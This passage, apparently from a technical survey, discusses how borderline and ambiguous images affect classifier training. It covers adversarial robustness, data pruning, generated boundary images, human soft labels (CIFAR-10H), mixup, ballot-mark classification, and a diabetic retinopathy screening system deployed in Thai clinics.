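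This is surprising for CIFAR-10, because Yang and colleagues measured an L∞ distance of at least 0.212 between training photographs of different classes, nearly seven times the attack's limit of 8/255. The attack evidently produces borderline images that aren't in the dataset. A network that scored 100% on this test would have to label many of these images differently from people.

Generated images also improve certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier provably labels correctly under any change within the budget. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports gains of up to 8% from generated data, and cites Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the training set added about 5%. If that trend continued, gaining another 10% would take four times as many images, and gaining 20% would take sixteen times as many.

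### Which images to keep

These diminishing returns suggest that many images teach a classifier little new. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied which images to discard and found that it is better to keep the hard ones when data are plentiful and the easy ones when data are scarce.

They first derived this rule for a linear classifier learning from random points that another linear classifier, the "teacher", had labelled. The procedure has three steps:

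1. Train a trial classifier briefly on all the data.
2. Use it to compute each point's margin.
3. Keep only the points with the smallest margins and train a new classifier on them.

Easy points show roughly where the teacher's boundary lies, and hard points fix its exact position. When there are few points to choose from, a new classifier trained on hard ones overfits because it hasn't learned the boundary's rough position. When there are many, the rough position is easy to learn, and the hard points refine it.

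Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a ResNet-18 on parts of CIFAR-10. Here they used a score called EL2N, which is the length of the difference between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over several networks trained for about ten epochs. With two classes, an image scores 0.014 if the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.99, and 0.71 if it lies on the boundary. Earlier work had used this score to discard the easier half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

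Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores for choosing which ImageNet images to keep, and most did poorly. One of the better scores, which also needed little computation, groups images by their internal values in a network trained without labels, then measures how far each image is from the centre of its group. The researchers used it to discard the most typical 20% of ImageNet without reducing accuracy. However, all ten scores made the imbalance between classes worse, and accuracy fell unless the researchers partly restored the balance.

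The trial classifier also limits how much data one can usefully discard. If its boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the true one, the theory predicts that pruning a very large dataset below 24% of its original size brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that scores of this kind generally stop working once 30% or less of the data remains.

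Sorscher and colleagues did not attack their networks, so their rule concerns clean accuracy. Under adversarial training, hard images can have the opposite effect.

### Ambiguous images under adversarial training

In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) scored each training image by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classified the attacked version correctly. They averaged the rankings from ten training runs. The least stable images tended to look ambiguous and lie close to the decision boundary. Some did not match their labels well, but they found that plain labelling errors could not account for the group.

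Removing images at random and retraining from scratch quickly lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When the least stable images were removed first, accuracy under attack fell by less than one percentage point, even after 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet had been removed. On CIFAR-10, removing fewer of the least stable images slightly increased robustness.

Robust overfitting also disappeared on CIFAR-10 once about 30% of the photographs were removed, but only if the removed photographs were the least stable ones. This supports the view that hard images cause robust overfitting, a question that Hameed and Buesser's results had left open.

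Dong and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test geometry-aware weighting, which gives extra weight to images near the boundary. Hitaj and colleagues' study did not include this test.

| Training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.07% | 51.04% | 48.12% |
| Geometry-aware weighting | 59.51% | 59.33% | 32.34% |

The method that looked more than seven points better under PGD was nearly 16 points worse under AutoAttack.

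Dong and colleagues don't recommend deleting ambiguous images, because ordinary training benefits from them. When they split CIFAR-10 in half, an ordinary network reached higher clean accuracy when trained on the less stable half. The benefit of removing unstable images also shrank as networks grew, and for the large WRN-34-10, removing the least stable 20% reduced robustness. A large enough network can apparently learn something useful from these images.

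It is less clear why ambiguous photographs harm smaller networks. Dong and colleagues suspect that the permitted changes around such photographs from different classes overlap, so that one altered image would need two labels. The distances Yang and colleagues measured rule this out for the CIFAR-10 training photographs, because even the closest pair from different classes is more than three times the maximum distance at which an overlap is possible. The network's internal representations of the photographs may still be hard to separate, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues saw after strong attacks.

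Sorscher's rule offers another explanation. If robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning, 50,000 photographs may be plentiful for ordinary learning but scarce for robust learning. The hard half would then be more useful in ordinary training and the easy half in adversarial training, as Dong and colleagues found. Repeating their experiment with millions of generated images would test this explanation. If it is correct, the hard images should become useful in adversarial training as the dataset grows.

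### A generator aimed at the boundary

The Connecticut researchers made swatches that lay near a scanner's threshold. A generator can also produce images near the boundary of the classifier that will train on them. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) did this in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, using a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives the class of image to produce.

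The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and fix its parameters.
2. Train the GAN with an extra penalty on images that this classifier finds easy.
3. Generate images for each class, and label each with the class that the generator was asked to draw.
4. Train the classifier further on a mixture of generated and real images.

The generator's loss becomes

L_G + β · KL(U ‖ P)

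where L_G is its usual loss and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the classifier's probabilities P are from U, an equal probability for every class. With two classes, the penalty is 0 when the classifier is split evenly and 1.6 when it gives one class a probability of 0.99.

With ten classes, the penalty targets boundary images less precisely. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 and divides the rest equally among the other classes, the penalty is 3.2. If it gives "dog" and "cat" 0.49 each, the image is on the boundary between them, but the penalty only falls to 2.6. It reaches 0 only when all ten classes have equal probability, so it favors images that resemble no particular class over images between two classes.

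Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.2% under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.9% on clean images. Their network was trained without adversarial examples, yet its accuracy under PGD is six points higher than the best accuracy under AutoAttack five years later, which came from a much larger network. They could not test their network against AutoAttack because it did not exist yet.

The experiment's other results make the 80.2% hard to believe. Tripling the budget of a one-step attack, from 0.01 to 0.03, lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size, left accuracy at 80.7%. An attack with no limit should succeed every time, so gradient masking probably explains these results, and the experiment is poor evidence that boundary images improve robustness.

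### Deliberate practice with a diffusion model

A classifier's boundary moves as it trains, so images generated near the original boundary may soon become easy to classify. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) therefore generate new images during training. They aim for clean accuracy without training on any real photographs, which they use only to check progress.

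Training starts on an ordinary set of generated images. When accuracy on the real photographs has stopped improving for a fixed number of checks, the generator makes a new batch of images that the current classifier is unsure of. These are added to the training set, and training continues until accuracy stalls again. At the end, the learning rate is reduced and no more images are added.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities,

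H = −Σ p_i log p_i

For two classes, the entropy H is 0.69 when the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when it gives one class 0.99. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, computes the classifier's entropy for that estimate, and shifts the next step in the direction that increases the entropy. A setting ω controls the size of the shift, and ω = 0 gives ordinary generation.

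In a controlled comparison on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, 400,000 images made this way gave the same accuracy as 3 million generated in advance. On the full 1,000 classes, 640,000 images made this way did better than 13 million generated in advance. The next table shows longer training runs. Its figures for images generated in advance come from earlier papers.

| Training images | ImageNet-100: number | Accuracy | ImageNet-1k: number | Accuracy |
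|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 130,000 | 88.5% | 1.3 million | 82.6% |
| Generated in advance | 6.5 million | 73.3% | 64 million | 54% |
| Deliberate practice | 1.9 million | 74.3% | 9.1 million | 55.1% |

The savings are large compared with other generated data, but real photographs are still far more useful for training. On ImageNet-100, training on real photographs gave 14 points higher accuracy with about a fifteenth as many images.

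An alternative to steering the generator is to generate a large pool of images and keep only those with the highest entropy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tried both and found that steering reached similar accuracy with about a fifth of the compute, even though each steered image took 1.82 times as long to make.

The hard images changed during training. When the researchers asked for a school bus early on, they got buses in odd colours or grey. Later buses had unusual shapes or appeared from unusual angles. The classifier had also made fewer errors on many of these images earlier in training than when they were added. A set of hard images chosen once, before training, would miss these changes.

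Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained a classifier by deliberate practice on 100 classes. It scored 52.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, compared with 37.1% for a classifier trained on real photographs. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that tend to fool classifiers, it scored 25.9%, compared with 33.5% for the one trained on real photographs. They didn't test their classifiers against adversarial attacks. Dong and colleagues' results also suggest caution about using images like those from deliberate practice in adversarial training, at least for small networks.

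### Generated borderline images with the wrong label

A classifier can be unsure of an image because it has not yet learned to recognise it, or because the image is ambiguous. Its prediction has high entropy in both cases. If a generator is asked for a school bus and steering produces something closer to a truck, the image still enters the training set labelled as a school bus.

Selecting uncertain images can concentrate labelling errors. Suppose that 1% of a generator's images have the wrong label, and that all of these are among the tenth that the classifier is least sure of. Keeping only that tenth raises the share of wrong labels to 10%. Adversarial training would make each error more harmful, because the classifier would have to learn the wrong label for both the image and every permitted variation of it.

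Both groups that generated uncertain images saw signs of this problem. Sun and colleagues attribute some lost clean accuracy to images the GAN generated in the wrong class. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on MNIST and 5.5 on Fashion-MNIST, even though they mixed in real images to limit the loss. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that selecting more strongly for uncertainty raised accuracy up to a point and then lowered it, probably because the most uncertain images included harmful outliers.

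The theory behind choosing hard images does not account for this risk. In the mathematical models of Sorscher and colleagues and of Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, a teacher labels every point correctly, however close it is to the boundary. According to the theory, the most examples should come from near the boundary, but real images there have the least reliable labels.

Some work on adversarial training avoids doubtful labels by selecting clear images instead of uncertain ones. According to Dong and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues (2020) used a classifier's predicted probabilities to pick additional images that fitted the original dataset well. This also excludes most of the borderline images. Training could instead use uncertain images without labels, for the stability part of Zhai and colleagues' error. The classifier then learns to keep its answer when the image changes slightly, although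 that answer may be wrong. Soft labels could record the doubt, provided that people supply them.

A program could apply deliberate practice to ballots by drawing fainter and fainter check marks until the classifier is unsure, but none too faint for election officials to count.

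## CIFAR-10H: recording human disagreement in the labels

A soft label can record how many people chose each class for an image, while a hard label names only one class even when people disagree. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected soft labels of this kind for the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Networks trained on these labels did better on unfamiliar photographs and, in most cases, against a weak attack, but a stronger attack still defeated them almost completely.

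### Fifty answers per photograph

The researchers recruited 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person sorted 200 photographs, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels around the picture. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the answers of the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The remaining 511,400 answers, about 51 per photograph, make up the CIFAR-10H dataset.

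The soft label lists each class's share of the answers. If 30 of 50 people chose "cat" and 20 chose "dog", the label is 0.6 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight classes. Most labels are less divided than this, because about 30% of the photographs account for most of the disagreement.

### Cross-entropy with a hard and a soft label

For a label p and a prediction q, the cross-entropy loss is

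H(p, q) = −Σ p_k ln q_k

For the photograph that 60% of people called a cat and 40% a dog, let q be the network's probability for "cat", and suppose the network gives the rest to "dog". The loss is −ln q with the hard label "cat", and −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) with the soft label.

| Predicted probability of "cat" | Loss, hard label | Loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
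| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.778 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training always pushes towards more certainty. With the soft label, the slope of the loss is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6, where the loss is lowest. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.99 nearly triples the loss.

The same holds for any number of classes. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) points out that cross-entropy is the sum of the label's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between label and prediction. The entropy doesn't depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only when the prediction equals the label.

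To match a soft label of 0.6 "cat" and 0.4 "dog", a classifier's logit for "cat" must exceed its logit for "dog" by only ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Matching an even split would put the photograph exactly on the decision boundary. Soft labels therefore don't require a wide margin around a disputed image, whereas adversarial training requires the same confident answer on the image and on every altered copy.

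Soft labels could help with faint ballot marks. In the darkness example from the first section, labeling a check mark at 0.15 as a "vote" puts the classifier's threshold at 0.11. If officials split evenly over that mark and the classifier fits their soft label, the threshold is 0.15. A blank at 0.05 then has to darken by 0.10 instead of 0.06 before the classifier counts it as a vote. Neither Connecticut study tried soft labels.

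### Accuracy on unfamiliar photographs

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network architectures on CIFAR-10H, once with the original hard labels and once with the soft labels. CIFAR-10H consists of photographs normally used for testing, so they tested on the 50,000 photographs normally used for training. Using the soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%.

They also built a harder test from ImageNet photographs of related but different subjects, such as zebras for "horse" and gazelles for "deer". Training on soft labels raised accuracy on this test from 49.4% to 51.4%. It also reduced the cross-entropy loss from 2.9 to 1.8, mainly because it made the networks much less confident when they were wrong. The networks were only slightly less confident when they were right.

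Another experiment tested whether the labels for individual photographs mattered, or only the general fact that cats look like dogs. The researchers trained networks on the 50,000 photographs and then further on CIFAR-10H. One version used the average soft label of each class, so that every dog photograph had the same label. For the VGG network, the loss against people's answers on new photographs was 0.54 with hard labels, 0.42 with class averages and 0.34 with individual soft labels, so the individual labels helped more than the class averages did.

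### Robustness to one-step and multi-step attacks

Peterson and colleagues attacked these further-trained networks with L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Under a one-step gradient attack, accuracy averaged over the eight architectures was 20.8% with hard labels and 24.5% with soft labels. Accuracy was higher with soft labels for five architectures, lower for two and the same for one. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%.

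PGD reduced the hard-label networks' accuracy to 0% and the soft-label networks' to 1%. Nobody appears to have tested these networks since with AutoAttack, a stronger attack, but it could lower their accuracy by at most about one more percentage point.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that human labels make classifiers more robust, partly because the loss after an attack was about half as large and rose more slowly during PGD. This is weak evidence, because loss can fall without any change in the predicted classes. If a network's logit for a wrong class is 7.9 higher than its logit for the correct class, its loss is about 7.9. Halving all its logits cuts the loss to about 4.0 but leaves every prediction the same. VGG's results look much like this: its loss under the one-step attack fell from 7.9 to 4.1, but its accuracy rose only from 7% to 8%. Soft labels keep logits small on disputed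 images, so one would expect a lower loss even if the decision boundary had not moved.

There is also little reason to expect a large gain, because a soft label describes the photograph itself and doesn't constrain how the classifier labels slightly altered copies. For the many photographs on which people nearly agree, the soft label is also almost the same as a hard label.

Soft labels may be more useful when added to adversarial training. Temporal ensembling, which works in a similar way, raised the best AutoAttack score by two points in Hameed and Buesser's tests. Human labels might do as well or better, but the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10H are probably too few for robust learning.

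### Mixup: blending two images and their labels

Soft labels don't have to come from people. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced, makes them by blending random pairs of training images:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j
ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Here x_i and x_j are the images, y_i and y_j are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.6, mixing a cat image with a dog image produces a double exposure in which the cat is somewhat stronger, and the label is 0.6 "cat" and 0.4 "dog". A network that fits such labels changes its output gradually along the line between the two images.

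Mixup lowered the CIFAR-10 test error of a ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2%. This improvement depended on blending the labels as well as the images. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues blended only the images and gave each blend the hard label of the closer image, the error was 5.2% at best, the same as the best result of ordinary training.

Mixup's results against attacks followed the same pattern as those of the human labels. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255, with the accuracy for ordinary hard labels before each arrow. The mixup networks are ResNet-101s trained on ImageNet.

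| Soft labels from | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| People, CIFAR-10 | 20.8% → 24.5% | 0% → 1% |
| Mixup, ImageNet | 9.3% → 24.8% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues correctly describe mixup as making the network 2.7 times more robust to the one-step attack (24.8/9.3), but a ten-step attack removed nearly all of the gain. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) reports a similar result for blending a network's internal values instead of its input images. Accuracy under a one-step attack was 77.5%, compared with 36.3% without mixup, but the method brought no significant improvement under PGD.

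*Manifold Mixup* explains that blending only covers the directions from one training image towards another, while an attack can use any direction. A network that fitted the blended labels perfectly would keep its prediction until the image was halfway towards any training image of another class. On CIFAR-10 that distance is well beyond the usual attack budget, but PGD can change the image in other directions.

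Mixup labels also differ from human ones. Peterson and colleagues object that mixup treats every pair of classes alike, although a cat resembles a dog far more than it resembles a truck. Mixup can also distort disagreement that the labels already record. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which 1/4 of the labels are positive at x = −1 and 3/4 at x = 1. A logistic model trained normally predicts both shares exactly, but mixup makes the slope gentler, which moves both predictions towards 1/2.

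### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, argue that a gradual transition between classes makes a network more robust. They measure it along the line from a training image x_r to an adversarial example x_s made from it. If g is the probability of the first class minus that of the second, the thickness is the average of

‖x_r − x_s‖ × (share of the line on which α < g < β)

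The experiments mostly used α = 0 and β = 0.75. With two classes, this range runs from an even split to probabilities of 87.5% and 12.5%.

On CIFAR-10, mixup produced thicker decision boundaries than ordinary training, and networks with thicker boundaries were more robust to noise, blur and similar corruptions. Thickness fell each time the researchers cut the learning rate. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy, with a smaller gap between training and test images. An estimate of the average margin did not distinguish between these networks.

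However, thickness depends on the network's confidence as well as on where its boundary lies. For a two-class linear classifier, the thickness with these settings is ln 7/‖w‖, or about 1.95/‖w‖. Halving the weights and the offset doubles the thickness but leaves the boundary and every margin unchanged. Part of the correlation between thickness and robustness may therefore come from training choices that affect both, such as a penalty on large weights.

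The researchers then tried to thicken the boundary further with "noisy mixup", which replaces one of the two photographs in some blends with an image of random noise. The noise has its own class, "none", so the label of such a blend is split between "none" and the photograph's class. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted photographs | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
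|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 25.7% | 11.7% |

Noisy mixup kept more accuracy under PGD than any other method in this section without adversarial training. Its accuracy is still far below the 52.6% that Hameed and Buesser's adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup scored only 1.5% at the same perturbation budget.

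### Later work on annotator disagreement

Recent studies of CIFAR-10H have focused on accuracy and on how closely predictions match people's answers. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on 8,000 of the photographs and tested it on the other 2,000, with ten runs per method. One of the methods they compared was label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others equally.

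| Training labels | Accuracy | Loss against people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.728 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.626 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.553 |
| Human soft labels | 86.9% | 0.510 |
| One answer drawn at random per epoch | 87.0% | 0.505 |

Mixup was the most accurate, but the human labels produced predictions closer to people's answers. The last method uses only hard labels. The disputed photograph is labeled a cat in about 60% of epochs and a dog in the rest, so the average loss is the same as with the soft label.

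Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also gave each photograph another photograph's soft label, and accuracy fell to 12%. They take this as a sign that each image needs its own distribution of answers, but the swap gave most photographs the wrong main class, which would ruin training by itself. The class averages that Peterson and colleagues used are a better test of this.

Singh and colleagues picked 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H so that images people disagreed about were better represented. Networks trained on soft labels diverged 32% less from people's answers than those trained on majority labels. Accuracy was 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with majority labels, a difference well within chance. Singh and colleagues also claim improved robustness, by which they mean that the networks could train for longer before overfitting.

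Some of the benefit of asking many people may come from correcting mistakes in the original labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates this effect from the benefit of recording disagreement by comparing original labels, new majority labels and soft labels. On a dataset of harder, more ambiguous images, soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy over the new majority labels. On ordinary MNIST digits, correcting the labels made almost no difference, and soft labels helped much less than on the ambiguous images.

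### Images made to be ambiguous

Ordinary datasets contain few images that people disagree about, so some researchers generate them. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes digits generated either near a classifier's decision boundary or where two classifiers disagree. Without further constraint, these digits were often unrecognisable rather than ambiguous. Using a diffusion model to keep them closer to real handwriting increased their effect on what people saw. In *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues built a dataset of optical illusions that each combine two animals.

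The label of such an image has to come from people. For *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated series of images that change gradually from one concept to another. Classifiers switched their answer at a different point than people did, and not at the midpoint of the series. A generator's halfway image therefore shouldn't automatically be labeled 0.5 for each class, and a classifier's uncertainty isn't a substitute for human disagreement. These three studies mainly test people and existing models, so they don't show how training on such images would affect robustness.

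### Cost, careless answers and final decisions

Peterson and colleagues paid each worker $1.50 for about 15 minutes. The total was roughly $3,900, or 39 cents per photograph. At that rate, labeling the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs would cost about $19,000, and ImageNet's 1.3 million about $500,000. Labeling the 17,605 drawn marks in the Connecticut ballot dataset would cost about $6,800, though trained election officials would charge more than anonymous web workers.

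Fewer answers per image may be enough. With only five answers per photograph, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's soft-label networks had a loss of 0.586, about two thirds of the way from the majority-vote result to the result with all the answers. But small samples give noisy labels. If 60% of all people would say "cat", the share who say it has a standard error of 7 percentage points in a sample of 50 and 22 points in a sample of five. Another option is to ask each person for probabilities, but *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) warns that people often find it hard to give accurate ones.

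Disagreement can also come from carelessness. Each worker saw about ten attention checks and could fail two without being excluded. If 4% of clicks were slips, a clear photo of a dog would get about two wrong votes out of 51, and training on those votes would push the network to assign "dog" a probability of only 96%.

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its 32 by 32 pixel pictures make people's answers vary more. Many of the disputed animals might be easy to recognise in the full-size photograph. The soft label is still reasonable for a classifier that is given only the small picture, but a sharper picture is the better remedy.

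Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one. This argument suits questions of taste, such as whether a message is polite, but is less convincing for a photograph of a dog, which shows a dog even if 60% of people say "cat". On a ballot, the law decides what counts as a vote, and the Humboldt labellers disagreed about the type of some marks but not about whether the voter meant to vote. In medicine, specialists often settle a disputed image by adjudication.

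An election office also has to turn each probability into a decision about the vote. If the software picks the more probable class, predictions of 0.6 and 0.99 lead to the same decision. The difference matters only if the office handles uncertain marks separately. With a cut-off of 0.95, like the one in the Humboldt study, a person would check a mark at 0.6 but not one at 0.99.

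## Diabetic eye screening: borderline scans in a deployed classifier

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early, so most guidelines recommend yearly eye checks for people with diabetes. Google trained a neural network to classify photographs of the retina and later installed such a system in clinics in Thailand. Some photographs were hard to classify because the disease was borderline, and others because the image quality was poor.

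### The 2016 classifier

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) used 128,175 photographs from screening sites in the United States and three eye hospitals in India. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times on a five-step scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative retinopathy.

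The most important cut-off is between mild and moderate retinopathy. Retinopathy is "referable" if it is moderate or worse, or if there are signs of swelling near the centre of the retina (macular oedema). Guidelines recommend yearly screening below the cut-off and closer follow-up above it. Gulshan and colleagues deliberately included extra abnormal images for training. Mild and moderate cases, on either side of the cut-off, made up 46.5% of the development set but only 15.8% of the main test set.

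The network gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 and flags it as referable if the score is above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of referable photographs that the network flags. Specificity is the share of non-referable photographs that it leaves unflagged. The researchers tested two thresholds on photographs from American clinics (EyePACS-1) and French hospitals (Messidor-2).

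| Test set | Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 | high specificity | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| EyePACS-1 | high sensitivity | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Messidor-2 | high specificity | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| Messidor-2 | high sensitivity | 96.1% | 93.9% |

EyePACS-1 had 8,788 gradable photographs, 683 of them referable. With the first threshold, the network missed 66 referable photographs and raised 150 false alarms. With the second, it missed about 17 and raised about 535. Changing the threshold moves the decision boundary without retraining, but it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

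### Eight ophthalmologists and one label

The majority vote of eight ophthalmologists determined the correct label for each EyePACS-1 photograph. All eight agreed on 85.6% of the non-referable photographs but on only 19.6% of the referable ones. Four votes were enough to make a photograph referable, so an even split got the same label as a unanimous vote for referral, whereas soft labels would have distinguished the two.

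Gulshan and colleagues also tested how many grades each photograph needs. Extra grades on the training photographs brought no improvement. Developers use a separate tuning set to choose a network's settings and check its progress. Having one grade per photograph in that set, instead of an average of 4.5, lowered measured performance by 36%. The network was the same each time and only the labels used to score it changed, so the drop shows that unreliable labels can make a classifier look much worse than it is.

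One likely reason extra training grades did not help is that random grading mistakes largely cancel out over 100,000 photographs. Mistakes that most graders share remain, even after a majority vote. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that their network may do worse on subtle signs of disease that most ophthalmologists would miss.

### Adjudication by retina specialists

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tried to correct the shared mistakes through adjudication. Three retina specialists graded each photograph independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

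In a test set of 1,813 gradable photographs, the consensus was that 210 showed moderate or worse retinopathy. Working alone, the specialists each found between 74% and 82% of these. Their majority vote found 88.1% and missed 25. The majority graded 22 of those 25 as having no retinopathy, so most of the misses were not close calls between "mild" and "moderate".

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193. A retina specialist reviewed the reasons:

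- In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.
- In 39 cases, the dispute was over whether a spot was real or an artifact, such as dust on the lens.
- In 30 cases, it was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

If there are no other signs of disease, a microaneurysm means mild retinopathy and a haemorrhage means moderate, so whether a patient is referred can depend on how a single red dot is classified. The specialists also found that the written definitions left some cases unclear, and many of their disagreements disappeared once they had settled on more precise ones.

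Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 3,737 development photographs, equal to 0.22% of the more than 1.6 million in the training set. They used these photographs as the tuning set, to choose settings such as image resolution, and not to train the network's parameters.

The next table compares three networks by the area under the curve (AUC) for detecting moderate or worse retinopathy. The AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen photograph with moderate or worse retinopathy higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

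| Network | AUC against specialists' majority | AUC against adjudicated consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 design, 299 by 299 pixels | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| 2016 design, 779 by 779 pixels | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New network, 779 by 779 pixels | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The AUC, measured against the consensus, rose from 0.942 to 0.986. Krause and colleagues conclude that a small set of adjudicated grades allows substantial improvements. However, the new network also had a newer architecture and was trained on 13 times as many photographs, at a higher resolution. The researchers did not tune a comparison network on ordinary labels, so the effect of adjudication alone is unknown.

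Their results for mild retinopathy show how better tuning labels can help. A microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less at the lower resolution, but about seven at the higher one. Increasing the resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was used as the reference, but by less than 0.01 when the majority vote was used. The majority had graded 58 of the 125 mild photographs as healthy, so a network that found the disease in those photographs would have been scored as wrong on them. Developers relying on majority labels would have seen little reason to increase the resolution.

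The new network had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3% for moderate or worse disease. It wrongly flagged 75 of the 125 photographs showing mild disease, the grade just below the cut-off, but only 48 of the 1,478 healthy ones. This difference arose partly because the researchers had chosen a threshold that favoured sensitivity.

Krause and colleagues left adjudicating the training labels to future work. They also did not test the network on adversarial examples, so their results don't show whether cleaner labels would make it more robust.

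### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

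The system was designed to reject photographs below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of all photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) puts the rejection rate in Thailand at 8% to 39%. If each patient has one photograph per eye and the system rejects a fifth of all photographs, about 36% of patients will have at least one rejected if the two eyes fail independently, or 20% if bad photographs always come in pairs.

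Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some clinics had no room suitable for taking good pictures. Cameras also varied. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists models from 2 to 18 megapixels in Thailand's national screening programme.

When the classifier rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses spent time retaking photographs or trying to edit them, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse told the researchers that the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

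Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, attributes the refusals to training with high-quality images, but the 2016 development set suggests a more complicated cause. Graders assessed the quality of 69,598 of its photographs and found a quarter of them not fully gradable. Gulshan and colleagues also trained their network to predict whether a photograph was gradable. If the Thai system was trained in a similar way, its training data included many poor photographs, and it learned to refuse them. The data may have lacked poor photographs with a reliable diagnosis, from which the system could have learned to diagnose such images.

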